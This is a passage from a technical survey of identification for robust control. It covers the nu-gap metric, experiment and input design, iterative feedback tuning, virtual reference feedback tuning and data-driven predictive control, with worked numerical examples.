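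*System identification for achieving robust performance* (2012) connects the size of the uncertainty with the control criterion and shows in an example that the resulting sets allow better robust performance than existing approaches. *Selecting uncertainty structures in identification for robust control with an automotive application* (2012) reports an experiment on an automotive system in which the control-relevant set outperformed the general dual Youla set, which in turn outperformed additive uncertainty and other traditional structures.

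### Measuring the distance to an unknown plant

The guarantees in the table above use the true plant, which the engineer does not know. A guarantee for a real plant requires an upper bound on the gap, which data can provide only under further assumptions.

Bombois and colleagues take the confidence ellipsoid from prediction-error identification and compute the worst-case nu-gap, which is the largest distance between the model and any plant whose parameters lie in the ellipsoid. They solve a convex optimisation problem at each frequency, which standard software does reliably, and take the largest result. The winding-number condition needs checking for only one plant in the set. Any controller whose margin on the model exceeds the worst-case gap then stabilises every plant in the set, which includes the real one with 95 per cent probability. In their simulated example, one experiment gave a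 set with a smaller worst-case gap than another experiment did. A controller with a moderate margin was guaranteed to stabilise every plant in the first set but had no such guarantee for the second, and an exact test confirmed that it failed for some plants in the second. Researchers have since designed inputs that minimise the worst-case gap.

The model under test may be simple, but the stated probability holds only if the ellipsoid comes from a full-order model, so certifying a simple model requires first identifying the full plant. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2002) make this step explicit in *Model validation for control and controller validation*, where the engineer fits a full-order model to obtain the set of models and may then design from a simpler model inside it.

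Other methods try to bound the bias error without a full-order model of the plant. Goodwin and collaborators treated the missing dynamics as a random process and estimated its variance from data, which works only for models linear in their parameters. Ljung proposed fitting a second, full-order model to the error of the first. A third group assumes hard limits on the noise and on the plant's response. Gevers and colleagues point out that such limits are difficult to justify and typically lead to conservative sets, because the methods allow for the worst possible noise instead of averaging it out.

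Uninformative data, as well as conservatism, can make a set useless. If the input has little energy and the record is short, the ellipsoid is huge, and Gevers and colleagues observe that almost any model would pass such a validation test. A designer would notice the problem because the worst-case gap would be close to 1.

Date and Cantoni estimate the distance between the model and the plant directly from noisy frequency responses. Their algorithm searches for the plant closest to the model that could have produced the data with noise no greater than a stated level, so the estimate is meant to lie below the true distance. A large estimate is evidence against the model, but a small one does not show that the model is good. In their simulation, with 25 frequencies and about 10 per cent noise, the estimate exceeded 0.14 at low frequencies, so every controller that stabilises both the model and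 the plant gives closed loops that differ by at least that much.

The same simulation shows that Vinnicombe's theorem can be conservative. The controller had a margin of 0.22 on the model, but the true distance between the model and the plant was about 0.28 at low frequencies. The theorem therefore would not have guaranteed stability, although the controller did stabilise the plant.

### How much a large gap proves

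In *Is the ν-Gap Metric Useful for Industrial Applications?*, Urs Christen, an engineer at Ford's research centre in Aachen, doubts that the nu-gap helps in practice. Christen gives two plants with a gap of 0.98 but equal margins of 0.71 under unit feedback. They differ mainly at very low frequencies, where the second has hardly any gain. A large gap implies only that some controller with a good margin on one plant would destabilise the other. It gives no information about the controller the engineer wants to use and does not help to find a better one.

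Christen's other example concerns the weights. The plant has two inputs and two outputs, and its gain depends strongly on the direction of the input. In the perturbed version, one output is 10 per cent smaller and the other 10 per cent larger. Christen used two controllers as weights, one that copes with this change and one that does not.

| Controller used as weight | Gap with the weight at the plant's input | Gap with the weight at the plant's output |
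|---|---|---|
| Fails to control the perturbed plant adequately | 0.053 | 0.91 |
| Controls both plants well | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The controller that fails has the smallest gap. It inverts the plant, so with the weight at the input, the product of plant and controller is a pair of identical, independent loops, and a 10 per cent change in each is harmless. The theorem correctly guarantees stability, but counting the whole controller as part of the plant means that the margin no longer covers some of the signals the designer cares about, such as the plant's input.

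Christen recommends a simpler check, which is to design a controller for the model and then compute the weighted performance measure for each perturbed plant. For the controller that fails, this measure rises from 0.75 to 3.30, above the limit of 1. The check is less conservative than the nu-gap because it tests the actual controller. But it covers only the perturbed plants that someone lists, whereas the nu-gap covers every linear plant within a given distance.

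This disagreement is part of a larger one about what makes an uncertainty set suitable for control. In 2005, Gevers found no clear consensus on a definition and discussed two candidates. Under the first, a set is control-oriented if many controllers work for every plant in it, which is the idea behind the worst-case nu-gap. But having many such controllers does not necessarily make a satisfactory one easier to find. Under the second, a set is control-oriented if the chosen controller performs nearly as well on the worst plant in the set as on the model. This is closer to what engineers want, but it depends on the particular controller, so the circular dependence between model and controller also arises between set and controller. The control-relevant sets of Oomen and Bosgra follow the second definition, again using the present controller in place of the new one.

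Later research has made the distance more flexible. *Distance Measures for Uncertain Linear Systems* (Lanzon and Papageorgiou, 2009) defines a general distance and a matching stability margin for several kinds of uncertainty, with the nu-gap as the special case for normalised coprime factors. An engineer who knows that the error is additive, for example, can use a distance designed for that. Brinsmead (2002) notes that other researchers have extended related metrics to nonlinear systems. The choice of model order has also become part of the problem. *A Robust-Control-Relevant Perspective on Model Order Selection* (van Herpen, Oomen and Bosgra) argues that the engineer should choose the complexity of the model and of the uncertainty bound together, by their effect on worst-case performance. The model has to include any dynamic effect that limits performance, so that the controller can compensate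 for it explicitly.

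## Designing experiments for robust controllers

A certificate for a controller depends on the uncertainty set behind it, and the experiment determines that set. Gevers demonstrates the effect with a simulated plant,

y(t) = 1.4y(t−1) − 0.45y(t−2) + u(t−1) + 0.25u(t−2) + e(t),

under proportional feedback u = r − Cy, which is stable for gains up to 2.2. An engineer who knows the structure but not the four coefficients fits them to 1,000 samples, computes the 95 per cent confidence ellipsoid and looks for the largest gain that stabilises every plant in it. With white noise of unit variance as the input, this gain averaged 1.36 over 100 runs. With data from a loop that had a gain of 1 and a white reference signal, it averaged 2.04 and varied much less from run to run.

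Both experiments used the same model structure, fitting criterion and number of samples. The loop becomes unstable when 0.45 + 0.25C reaches 1, so the engineer needs accurate values for these two coefficients. The second experiment supplied them, which a prefilter could not have done because it adds no information. Gevers and Bombois, in *Input Design*, note that for a full-order model identified in open loop with a fixed record length, only the input spectrum can shape the parameter errors. The claim that the experiment matters more than the criterion rests on this result, and it is weaker for restricted-complexity models, where the criterion also affects the bias.

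The comparison also favors the second experiment. Gevers gave both experiments the same output variance, which allowed about 65 times as much input power under feedback. Some of the second experiment's advantage therefore comes from the extra power rather than from collecting data in closed loop.

### From the input spectrum to a set of plants

Let P now stand for the covariance matrix of the estimated parameters. The confidence ellipsoid is

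U = {θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) < χ²},

where χ² sets the probability. For four parameters and 95 per cent, it is 9.49. To change the shape of the resulting uncertainty set, the engineer has to change P.

The inverse of P is the information matrix. For an open-loop experiment with N samples and noise variance λ, it is

P⁻¹ = (N/2πλ) ∫ F(ω) F(ω)* Φu(ω) dω + R,

with F = (∂G/∂θ)/H. The vector F measures how strongly the plant's response at each frequency depends on each parameter, relative to the noise model. R is the information that the noise itself provides about the parameters, and the input does not affect it. The input spectrum Φu enters linearly, so doubling the power at some frequency doubles the information from that frequency.

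The covariance is the inverse of this matrix, so it is not linear in the spectrum. The Schur complement, a tool from matrix algebra, converts a bound on the covariance into a condition on a matrix that is linear in the spectrum. For a single parameter with information m, the variance 1/m is at most γ exactly when the matrix with rows (γ, 1) and (1, m) has no negative eigenvalue, since both conditions mean that γm ≥ 1. The entries of this matrix are linear in γ and m, and a condition of this form is called a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. The spectra that satisfy it form a convex set, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum. The interior-point methods of the 1990s made such problems practical to solve.

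A spectrum still has infinitely many values. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues, in *Optimal Experiment Design for Open and Closed-Loop System Identification*, describe two ways to reduce it to a finite number of unknowns. The engineer can restrict the input to white noise passed through a filter with a fixed number of coefficients, which loses some performance but can handle a limit on the power at each frequency. Alternatively, the engineer can optimise over a few weighted averages of the spectrum, called moments, which determine the information matrix completely. This second method is exact but cannot handle limits at individual frequencies. Either way, the engineer must then construct a signal with the resulting spectrum. A sum of sine waves always works, and theory from the 1970s shows that d(d + 1)/2 + 1 of them are enough for d parameters, or 11 for the four-parameter plant above.

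### Accuracy for one task at the expense of another

A control objective tells the engineer which parameter errors matter. Let J(θ) be the cost, on the real plant, of the controller designed from θ. It has its minimum at the true parameters θ0, so for small errors

J(θ̂) − J(θ0) ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ0)ᵀ J″ (θ̂ − θ0),

where J″ is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaged over the noise, this loss is tr[W P] with W = ½J″. The design problem is then

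minimise tr[W P] over Φu, subject to a limit on the input power.

Designers in the 1970s used criteria that did not depend on a controller. D-optimal design minimises the determinant of P, which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid. E-optimal design shortens the ellipsoid's longest axis by minimising the largest eigenvalue of P. Gevers and Ljung connected experiment design to control in 1986, for controllers that minimise the variance of the output.

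The effect of W is easiest to see with two parameters. Let

y(t) = b₁u(t−1) + b₂u(t−2) + e(t),

and let the input have power 1 and a correlation r between successive samples. The information matrix is N/λ times the matrix with rows (1, r) and (r, 1). Inverting it gives a variance of 2/(1 + r) for b₁ + b₂ and 2/(1 − r) for b₁ − b₂, in units of λ/N. The sum is the plant's static gain, and the difference is, apart from its sign, the gain at the highest frequency that the sampling can represent.

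| Correlation r | Variance of b₁ + b₂ | Variance of b₁ − b₂ | Nine times the first plus the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 20 | 29.5 |

Compared with r = 0, a slowly varying input with r = 0.9 almost halves the variance of the static gain but makes the variance of the high-frequency gain ten times as large. This input would suit someone who only wants to hold the output at a constant level with a constant input. If the controller depends on both gains, and squared errors in the static gain are weighted nine times as heavily as those in the high-frequency gain, W has the rows (10, 8) and (8, 10). The last column is then tr[W P], which is smallest at r = 0.5. A D-optimal design has r = 0 whatever the task.

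### Bounds at every frequency

A low average loss does not rule out instability for an unlucky estimate. Henrik Jansson and Håkan Hjalmarsson therefore set a limit at each frequency. They considered

Δ(ω) = T · (G0 − Ĝ)/Ĝ,

where T is the transfer function from reference to output in the designed loop. Rivera and colleagues' stability check after prefiltering was that |Δ| should stay below 1 at all frequencies.

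One version of the design requires the variance of Δ to stay below a chosen bound b(ω). As Gevers and colleagues explain, a first-order approximation turns this into

|T/G0|² · g* P g ≤ b(ω) for all ω, with g = ∂G/∂θ.

This is a condition on tr[W P] with a different W for each frequency. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma replaces these infinitely many conditions with a single LMI. A stricter version requires |Δ| to stay below a limit for every model in the confidence ellipsoid. In both versions, the input has to supply enough information at the frequencies where a relative error would endanger the loop, and the optimisation determines how to divide the input power among frequencies.

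### A smaller worst-case nu-gap

Hildebrand and Gevers (2003) chose the input to minimise the worst-case nu-gap between the identified model and the plants in the uncertainty set. With a smaller gap, more controllers are guaranteed to stabilise the whole set. The nu-gap is not a smooth function of the input spectrum, but they proved that the problem is quasiconvex, so standard algorithms can still find the global optimum. They also derived a simpler criterion that approximates the gap when the uncertainty ellipsoid is small.

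They tested both criteria on a simulated second-order plant in 500 runs. Each run started with 1,000 samples of white-noise input, from which they estimated the plant and designed the inputs for four separate experiments of the same length and power.

| Input | Mean worst-case nu-gap |
|---|---|
| White noise (preliminary experiment) | 0.1345 |
| Designed for the worst-case nu-gap | 0.0937 |
| Designed for the simpler approximation | 0.0927 |
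| D-optimal | 0.1434 |
| E-optimal | 0.1055 |

The D-optimal input did worse than white noise, although it minimizes the ellipsoid's volume. It is less clear whether the designed input's improvement over white noise justifies the preliminary experiment. For small ellipsoids the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so an engineer who ran white noise for all 2,000 samples could expect a gap of about 0.095, hardly more than the designed input's 0.093. The design gains more if the engineer uses the data from both experiments for the final estimate, since their information adds.

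### Doing no more than the controller needs

All these designs get as much accuracy as possible from a given amount of input power. An engineer with a performance target may not need that much, and Gevers and Bombois question doing more work than necessary. In *Least costly identification experiment for control*, Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006) reverse the problem. They fix the model uncertainty that the robust control specification can tolerate, then look for an experiment that achieves it while minimizing the experiment's length, its disturbance to normal operation, or a combination of the two.

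In the two-parameter example, suppose the controller can tolerate a variance of 1 for the static gain and 4 for the high-frequency gain. With input power p, the two variances are 2/(p(1 + r)) and 2/(p(1 − r)), so the requirements become p(1 + r) ≥ 2 and p(1 − r) ≥ 0.5. Adding them gives p ≥ 1.25, and r = 0.6 achieves this minimum. White noise (r = 0) needs p = 2 to meet the static-gain requirement, which reduces the variance of the high-frequency gain to 1 even though the controller can tolerate 4.

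The engineer must first work out how much uncertainty a real controller can tolerate. Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues, in *Cheapest open-loop identification for control*, assume a fixed design method that always achieves somewhat better performance on the model than is required on the plant, which leaves room for error. At each frequency they compute the largest model error that still guarantees the required performance, taking the worst case over a set of plausible models. They then find the weakest input that keeps the uncertainty below this limit at all frequencies.

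When the plant already runs under a controller, the input power is a poor measure of cost. Bombois, Scorletti and Van den Hof (2005), in *Least Disturbing Closed-Loop Identification Experiment for Control*, add an excitation signal to the reference and minimise

α_y · (power it adds to the output) + α_u · (power it adds to the input),

where the engineer chooses the two weights. The constraint is that the new controller must meet the performance specification for every plant in the confidence ellipsoid. They express this as an LMI without first enclosing the ellipsoid in a larger and simpler set, as the open-loop version does.

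The longer the record, the less excitation the experiment needs. Beyond a certain length it needs none, because the normal disturbances in the loop provide all the information the design requires. For some model structures this works only if the present controller is complex enough. A plant with years of suitable operating records may therefore need no special experiment, although the theory assumes that the plant did not change over those years.

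A designer who specifies the performance in advance still has to decide what level is good enough. In *Iterative Model Improvement for Model-based Control*, Forgione, Bombois and Van den Hof (2013) avoid this decision by adding up the performance losses over the controller's whole life. They divide the operating time into intervals and update the model and the controller after each one. The total loss in each interval is the loss from model error plus the disturbance from excitation. Excitation worsens performance in the current interval but may improve it in later ones.

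Suppose excitation of power p adds p to the control loss in the first interval, and the remaining model error adds c/p to the loss in each of m later intervals. The total added loss, p + mc/p, is smallest at p = √(mc). If the controller will run for a hundred times as many later intervals, the best excitation power is therefore ten times as large.

### How much a designed input saves

Barenthin, Jansson and Hjalmarsson (2005), in *Applications of Mixed H2 and H∞ Input Design in Identification*, simulated two benchmark plants to measure the benefit of optimal inputs. They required |Δ| to stay below 0.1 at all frequencies for at least 95 per cent of the estimated models. The first plant was a slow industrial process with a rise time of 227 seconds, sampled every 10 seconds. The optimal input, designed with knowledge of the plant, needed 500 samples, or less than an hour and a half of data.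 White noise of the same power needed about ten times as many samples, or almost 14 hours of data.

Since nobody knows the plant beforehand, Barenthin and colleagues also tried a two-stage procedure. They first collected 300 samples using a pseudo-random binary sequence, a signal that switches between two levels and resembles white noise. They estimated a model from these data, designed the best input for that model and applied it for another 500 samples. Of 1,000 simulated models, 98.3 per cent met the requirement. With a binary sequence of the same average power throughout, it took 3,600 samples to reach 96.4 per cent. The two-stage experiment took less than two and a quarter hours, compared with ten hours for the binary sequence. It was shorter by a factor of 4.5 instead of ten, but this figure includes the time spent on the first stage.

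The second plant was a flexible mechanical transmission with sharp resonances. Experiments on such a system take only seconds but can damage it, so the inputs were compared by power. With the true plant known and a fast target loop, white noise needed about ten times the power of the optimal input, which concentrated its power around the first resonance. In the two-stage version, a binary sequence needed six times the power for the same pass rate, about 92 per cent of the models.

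The saving depends on being allowed to excite the resonance. When Barenthin and colleagues limited the input power around it, the best input needed about 14 times as much power as it did without the limit. An engineer may have to impose such a limit to protect the structure.

### When the best experiment depends on the unknown plant

The function F in the information matrix depends on the true parameters, and usually W does too. The engineer therefore needs to know the plant to design the best experiment for identifying it. In the two-parameter example, only W depends on b₁ and b₂, because the output is linear in them, but most plant models are not linear in their parameters.

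Two-stage design replaces the true plant with a preliminary estimate, and works if the estimate is roughly right where it matters. Barenthin and colleagues also designed an input for the flexible transmission from a model that described the first resonance poorly. The input again concentrated its power around a resonance peak, but distributed it differently from the optimal input. Only 23 of the 100 models identified with it passed the test that 95 should have passed. The researchers think the two-stage procedure succeeded earlier because the binary sequence had excited the resonances well enough to give a good preliminary model.

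In Hildebrand and Gevers's simulations, the simplified criterion gave a slightly smaller worst-case nu-gap than the design that minimised the gap itself. They explain that the simplified criterion's optimum depends less on the preliminary estimate, and they found the same tendency with other plants.

In robust experiment design, the engineer instead chooses an input that is good enough for every plausible plant. Suppose a resonance lies at one of two frequencies, and only input power at the right one provides information about it. If the engineer puts all the power at one frequency, the variance is 1 if the guess is right and infinite if it is wrong. Splitting the power equally makes the variance 2 in either case. With ten possible frequencies, an equal split would give a variance of 10, so a short preliminary experiment that rules out most of them can be very valuable.

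The calculation becomes harder when the plausible plants form a continuous range. Dirkx and Tiels describe the usual min-max design as a semi-infinite program, which has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints. One practical simplification, suggested by Bombois and colleagues, is to check the design for a finite set of plants. Another is to update both the estimate and the input spectrum throughout the experiment.

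Researchers in learning theory have since returned to the task-weighted criterion. In 2025, Fujinami and colleagues gave the optimal LQR rate as tr(H·F⁻¹)/N, which has the same form as tr[W P], with H corresponding to W and F⁻¹/N to P. Researchers in active learning pursue the same idea for nonlinear models.

### When the model is too simple

Almost all of this theory assumes that the model family contains the plant. When it does not, which is called undermodelling, the input affects the value the estimate converges to as well as its variance. Gevers and Bombois wrote in about 2006 that results for undermodelling were just beginning to emerge.

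Suppose the engineer fits the one-parameter model y(t) = g·u(t−1) to the two-parameter plant, with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.5. For a long record, least squares gives g = b₁ + r·b₂. White noise gives g = 1, while a slowly varying input with r = 0.9 gives g = 1.45, close to the true static gain of 1.5. The slow input therefore makes the simple model almost right for slow control. For such cases, Gevers and Bombois report Hjalmarsson's advice to excite only the parts of the dynamics that the model needs to describe.

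The confidence interval does not reveal this bias. With white noise, unit noise variance and 10,000 samples, the 95 per cent interval for g is about 1.00 ± 0.02, which does not contain the true static gain. A longer record would only make the interval narrower. Minimising tr[W P] for the one-parameter model would reduce the scatter around g but would not account for the difference between g and the gain the controller needs.

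A guarantee requires the opposite kind of experiment. Suppose the engineer uses the full two-parameter model but follows the advice literally by applying a constant input, so that r = 1. The data determine b₁ + b₂ well but contain no information about b₁ − b₂, so the confidence set is unbounded in that direction. Under proportional feedback with gain K, stability requires |K·b₂| < 1. Because the set contains plants with arbitrarily large b₂, only zero gain stabilises them all. An engineer who wants a guarantee must therefore use some input power to excite dynamics that a simple model would leave out.

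## The view that the controller should be tuned directly from data

The methods described so far all use a model of the plant, although the engineer only needs a controller. Håkan Hjalmarsson, Marco Campi, Michael Safonov and others regard the model as an unnecessary step that adds its own errors. A PID controller, which acts on the tracking error, its integral and its derivative, has three parameters, while a model of the plant may have dozens, and a mistake in any of them can carry over to the controller.

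Direct tuning can also find controllers that no simple model leads to. For example, an engineer who adjusts the gain itself can reach a value of 6, which no weighted fit of the constant model g could produce. Gevers (2001) recounts in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* that a direct method called iterative feedback tuning grew out of an analysis of why repeated modelling and redesign can miss the best controller.

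The argument for direct tuning is weaker when the model family contains the plant. By the invariance of maximum likelihood, fitting a model first and designing the controller from it then loses nothing when the data record is long. Direct tuning is more attractive when the plant is too complex or too nonlinear to model accurately and the controller has to stay simple.

### Iterative feedback tuning

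Iterative feedback tuning improves a controller that is already running. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and colleagues (1998) use the cost

J(ρ) = (1/2N) · E Σ [(y(t) − y_d(t))² + λ u(t)²],

where ρ contains the controller's parameters, y_d is the desired response, λ penalises control effort, and E is the average over the disturbances. The gradient of this cost is

dJ/dρ = (1/N) · E Σ [(y − y_d) · dy/dρ + λ u · du/dρ].

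The engineer can measure y and u, but their derivatives depend on the unknown plant. Older adaptive controllers calculated the derivatives as if the loop already behaved as desired. Hjalmarsson's idea, first published in 1994, was to obtain them from the real loop.

Let T be the transfer function from reference to output, and C′ the derivative of the controller with respect to one of its parameters. The output is y = Tr + Sv. Differentiating T gives (C′/C)·T·S, and since S = 1 − T, the derivative of S is the same with a minus sign. Therefore

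dy/dρ = (C′/C) · T · S(r − v) = (C′/C) · T · (r − y),

because r − y = S(r − v). The engineer knows C′/C, and T(r − y) is simply the output that the loop produces when its reference is r − y. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Run the loop with its normal reference and record u and y.
2. Run it again with the recorded signal r − y as the reference. Filtering the new output and input by C′/C gives estimates of dy/dρ and du/dρ.
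3. Insert these estimates and the signals from the normal run into the formula for the gradient.
4. Change ρ by −γR⁻¹ times the gradient. The number γ sets the step size, and R is usually an approximation to the matrix of second derivatives, which the same signals provide.

Suppose, for example, that a gain K controls the plant 1/(s + 1). The engineer records only settled values, wants an output of 1 and sets λ = 0.1. At K = 1 the output settles at 0.5, so r − y is also 0.5. When the engineer uses this error as the reference in a second experiment, the output settles at 0.25. Since C′/C = 1/K = 1, the estimated derivative of the output with respect to K is also 0.25, which is exactly the derivative of K/(1 + K) at K = 1. With γ = 1, successive updates take the gain from 1 to 2.6, 5.1, 7.8, 9.6 and 10.0, reaching the optimum without the engineer knowing the plant's gain or time constant.

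Disturbances during the normal run do no harm, because the cost is supposed to include their effect. The special run has a new disturbance, which adds an error to the estimated derivatives. This error is independent of the normal run, so its product with the normal run's signals averages to zero, and the gradient estimate is unbiased. A controller that treats the reference and the measurement differently needs a third run, under normal conditions, to keep the estimate unbiased.

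If the controller only has to suppress disturbances, the normal reference is zero and the disturbances provide the excitation for tuning, whereas closed-loop identification would typically need an extra excitation signal.

Hjalmarsson proved that the parameters converge to stationary points of J, where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes a linear plant, but the plant can be of any order and the controller of any complexity. It also requires bounded disturbances with the same statistics in every run, loops that remain stable throughout, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning also estimate from trials how the cost depends on the controller's parameters, but they usually randomise the actions instead of using the linearity of the loop.

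### Results on real plants

The chemical company Solvay applied the method to PID controllers in furnaces, distillation columns and evaporators. Hjalmarsson and colleagues report that two to six iterations reduced the variance by 25 to 87 per cent. The smallest reduction was for a flow in an evaporator, and the largest was for the temperature on a tray of a distillation column. The next table gives the value of the cost function for that column, where each experiment lasted five hours. After every iteration the engineers used the gradient to predict this value for the next controller, so each measurement from the second iteration on can be compared with a prediction.

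| Iteration | Cost predicted one iteration earlier | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

An abnormal disturbance spoiled the second iteration, but the later predictions were fairly accurate. The control error was 70 per cent lower over a two-week period after the tuning than over one before it. The engineers kept the step size at 1 throughout, so the convergence proof, which requires shrinking steps, does not strictly cover this application.

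These are large improvements, but they partly reflect a poor starting point. The original controller on the column had too little gain and made little use of its derivative term. Hjalmarsson and colleagues remark that basic control loops in the process industry are often very badly tuned. They do not compare the result with a controller designed from a model of the same column. On a benchmark problem with a flexible transmission, which allows some comparison between methods, iterative feedback tuning met the performance specifications with the simplest controller structure.

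The method also worked on a servo motor with backlash, a nonlinearity caused by play between mechanical parts. The initial controller performed well without backlash, but with backlash it made the motor oscillate continuously. Six iterations with 30-second experiments produced a controller that rejected the test disturbance well. The derivation above assumes a linear loop, so it does not explain this success. Hjalmarsson argued that for small changes in the controller, the nonlinear loop can approximate its own linearisation.

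### Fitting the controller to a reference that nobody applied

Virtual reference feedback tuning avoids the repeated experiments. Campi and Savaresi (2006), in *Direct Nonlinear Control Design*, see this as its main advantage over methods that estimate a gradient from experiments on the plant. The engineer needs one record of u and y and a reference model M, the transfer function that the closed loop should have.

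The derivation starts by asking which reference would have produced the recorded output if the loop had behaved like M. The answer is the virtual reference r̄ = M⁻¹y. In that imagined loop, the controller would have received r̄ − y and produced the recorded input u. The engineer therefore looks for the controller that comes closest to turning r̄ − y into u, by minimising

(1/N) Σ [C(θ)(M⁻¹ − 1)L y − L u]²,

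where θ contains the controller's parameters and L is a prefilter. For a PID controller, and for any other controller that is linear in its parameters, this is an ordinary least-squares problem with a single minimum.

For example, let the unknown plant be y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + 0.1u(t). When the input jumps from 0 to 1, the recorded outputs are 0, 0.1 and 0.19. The engineer wants the closed loop to follow y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 0.5r(t), so the virtual reference is 2y(t+1) − y(t). Its first two values are 0.2 and 0.28, and the virtual errors are 0.2 and 0.18. A proportional-integral controller has the form

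u(t) = u(t−1) + a·e(t) + b·e(t−1).

Inserting the data gives 0.2a = 1 and 0.18a + 0.2b = 0, so a = 5 and b = −4.5. These values, found from three noise-free output samples, give a controller that makes the plant behave exactly as the engineer wanted.

If no controller in the chosen family can achieve M exactly, the prefilter becomes important. Carè, Torricelli and colleagues, in *A Toolbox for Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning (VRFT)*, give the best choice as

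L = W · M(1 − M) / Φu^½,

where W sets the importance of each frequency and Φu^½ is a filter whose squared magnitude equals the input spectrum. With this filter, the least-squares cost approximates the squared difference between the achieved loop and M. The factor M(1 − M) is the desired closed loop multiplied by its sensitivity function, and it also appears in Rivera's prefilter for control-relevant models. Even without a plant model, the fit has to be most accurate around crossover.

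Measurement noise biases the result, because y appears in the signal that the controller has to transform. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, a signal that correlates with the plant's true response but not with the noise. The engineer can obtain one by repeating the experiment with the same input, or by simulating the output with an identified model. The second option reintroduces a plant model, though Carè and colleagues point out that it can be very rough. For nonlinear plants, one record may not be enough. When Carè and colleagues tuned a linear controller for a nonlinear plant, the first attempt missed the desired step response, so they collected new data with the new controller in the loop and repeated the fit until the response was right.

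Unfalsified control, which Safonov and Tsao published in 1997, uses recorded data to reject controllers instead of fitting one. The engineer lists candidate controllers and, for each, calculates the reference that would have produced the recorded data with that candidate in the loop. For a gain K, this reference is y + u/K. If the plant in the last example has settled at y = 1 under u = 1, a gain of 1 would have needed a reference of 2, so the error would have been half the reference. For a gain of 10, the error would have been 9 per cent. If the specification allows 10 per cent, the data rule out K = 1, although nobody has tried that controller on the plant. As Hjalmarsson and colleagues note, the original scheme applies to systems without noise. Later data may also still rule out a candidate that has survived so far.

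### Predictive control from recorded trajectories

Predictive control seems to need a model, since the controller plans with forecasts. In 1999, Wouter Favoreel, Bart De Moor and Gevers proposed subspace predictive control, which obtains the forecasts from data in a single step. Let z contain the most recent inputs and outputs and u_f the planned inputs. The forecast of all outputs over the horizon is

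ŷ_f = Γz + G·u_f,

and least squares gives the matrices Γ and G from old records. As in Rossiter and Kouvaritakis's method, each step of the horizon has its own predictor. The engineer never estimates the plant's state equations or chooses their order.

Data-enabled predictive control, which Florian Dörfler and collaborators introduced in 2019, also avoids computing Γ and G, relying instead on a result known as the fundamental lemma. The engineer cuts a record into overlapping windows of L samples and makes them the columns of a Hankel matrix. For a linear plant without noise, every trajectory of length L is a weighted sum of these columns, provided that the matrix has rank mL + n, where m is the number of inputs and n is the plant's order. For example, a ten-sample window from a first-order plant with one input and one output contains 20 numbers, but the ten inputs and the initial state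 determine all of them, so eleven linearly independent windows are enough to describe every other window. At each sample, the controller chooses weights so that the resulting trajectory starts with the latest measurements and its continuation minimizes the control objective.

With noisy data this can fail badly. Suppose the plant is y = u, and two records with u = 1 have outputs of 1.1 and 0.9. The controller should minimise the objective (y − 2)² + u². If it gives the records weights of 10 and −10, the combined input is 0 and the combined output is 2, which comes entirely from amplified noise. The predicted objective is then 0. On the real plant, u = 0 gives y = 0 and an objective of 4, which is worse than the objective of 2 at u = 1.

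Adding a penalty on the weights, called regularisation, prevents this. In the example, a heavy penalty on the difference between the two weights makes them equal. The combined output is then u times the average of 1.1 and 0.9. This is the least-squares forecast, and the controller correctly chooses u = 1.

Dörfler, Coulson and Markovsky (2021) showed in *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations* that this connection is general. They wrote the indirect approach, identification followed by control, as two nested optimisation problems. Dropping the limit on the model's order and replacing the fitting problem with a penalty turns them into the regularised direct problem. One version of the penalty comes from subspace predictive control, and as its weight grows, the direct method and subspace predictive control come to produce the same plan.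 The penalty therefore acts as an implicit identification step. With a moderate weight, the control cost can still influence how the data are combined.

### Which approach wins?

Dörfler and colleagues expected the indirect approach to do better when the main problem is variance, as with a noisy linear plant, and the direct approach to do better when the main problem is bias, as with a nonlinear plant. Their simulation results matched these expectations. An identified linear model compresses the data into a few parameters, which averages out noise but discards everything the model cannot represent.

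Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *On Direct vs Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control*, also found that the direct method needs more data and that its results vary more between experiments. When the model order was too low, the indirect method had low variance but a bias that more data did not remove. When the order was higher than the plant's, the model fitted the noise and the direct method did better. Identifying a model first is therefore usually better when the engineer knows roughly the right order.

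Another advantage of a model is that it can incorporate prior knowledge. *Direct and Indirect Data-Driven Control with Prior Information about the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) considers a designer who already knows which combinations of state and input keep the plant at rest. This information can improve an indirect design, but the direct design in the paper cannot use it, because the plant's input matrix does not appear in the optimisation.

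*Fundamental Limits of Data-Driven Predictive Control* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives limits that hold for both approaches. It defines a method's risk as the expected extra cost compared with a controller designed from the true plant. A fixed controller that happens to suit one plant perfectly has no risk on that plant but may do very badly on others, so the paper adds up the risk over all plants of interest and derives a lower bound on the total. It compares the bound to a waterbed because a method that stays below it for some plants must exceed it for others.

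In the example with first-order plants, none of the three methods compared (certainty-equivalence control, subspace predictive control and data-enabled predictive control) was best throughout. For unbiased methods, the bound at each plant has the same form as the optimal rate tr(H·F⁻¹)/N for certainty equivalence. This limit comes from the information in the data, so leaving out the model does not avoid it. The analysis covers only linear plants with fully measured states and no constraints, so it does not settle the nonlinear case, where the evidence for direct methods is strongest.

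### What can go wrong on a running plant

Gradient tuning may stop at a local minimum. In *Iterative minimization of H2 control performance criteria*, Bazanella, Gevers and colleagues give conditions under which it reaches the best controller when the aim is to follow a reference. The controller must be linear in its parameters, the controller family must contain the ideal controller, and the reference must excite enough frequencies. Tuning that starts within some distance of the best controller then reaches it if, for all controllers within that distance, the phase of the sensitivity function is less than 90 degrees from that of the desired one at every frequency. The engineer can check this roughly with the data already collected for tuning. If the present controller is too far away, the engineer can begin with an easier objective and tighten it gradually.

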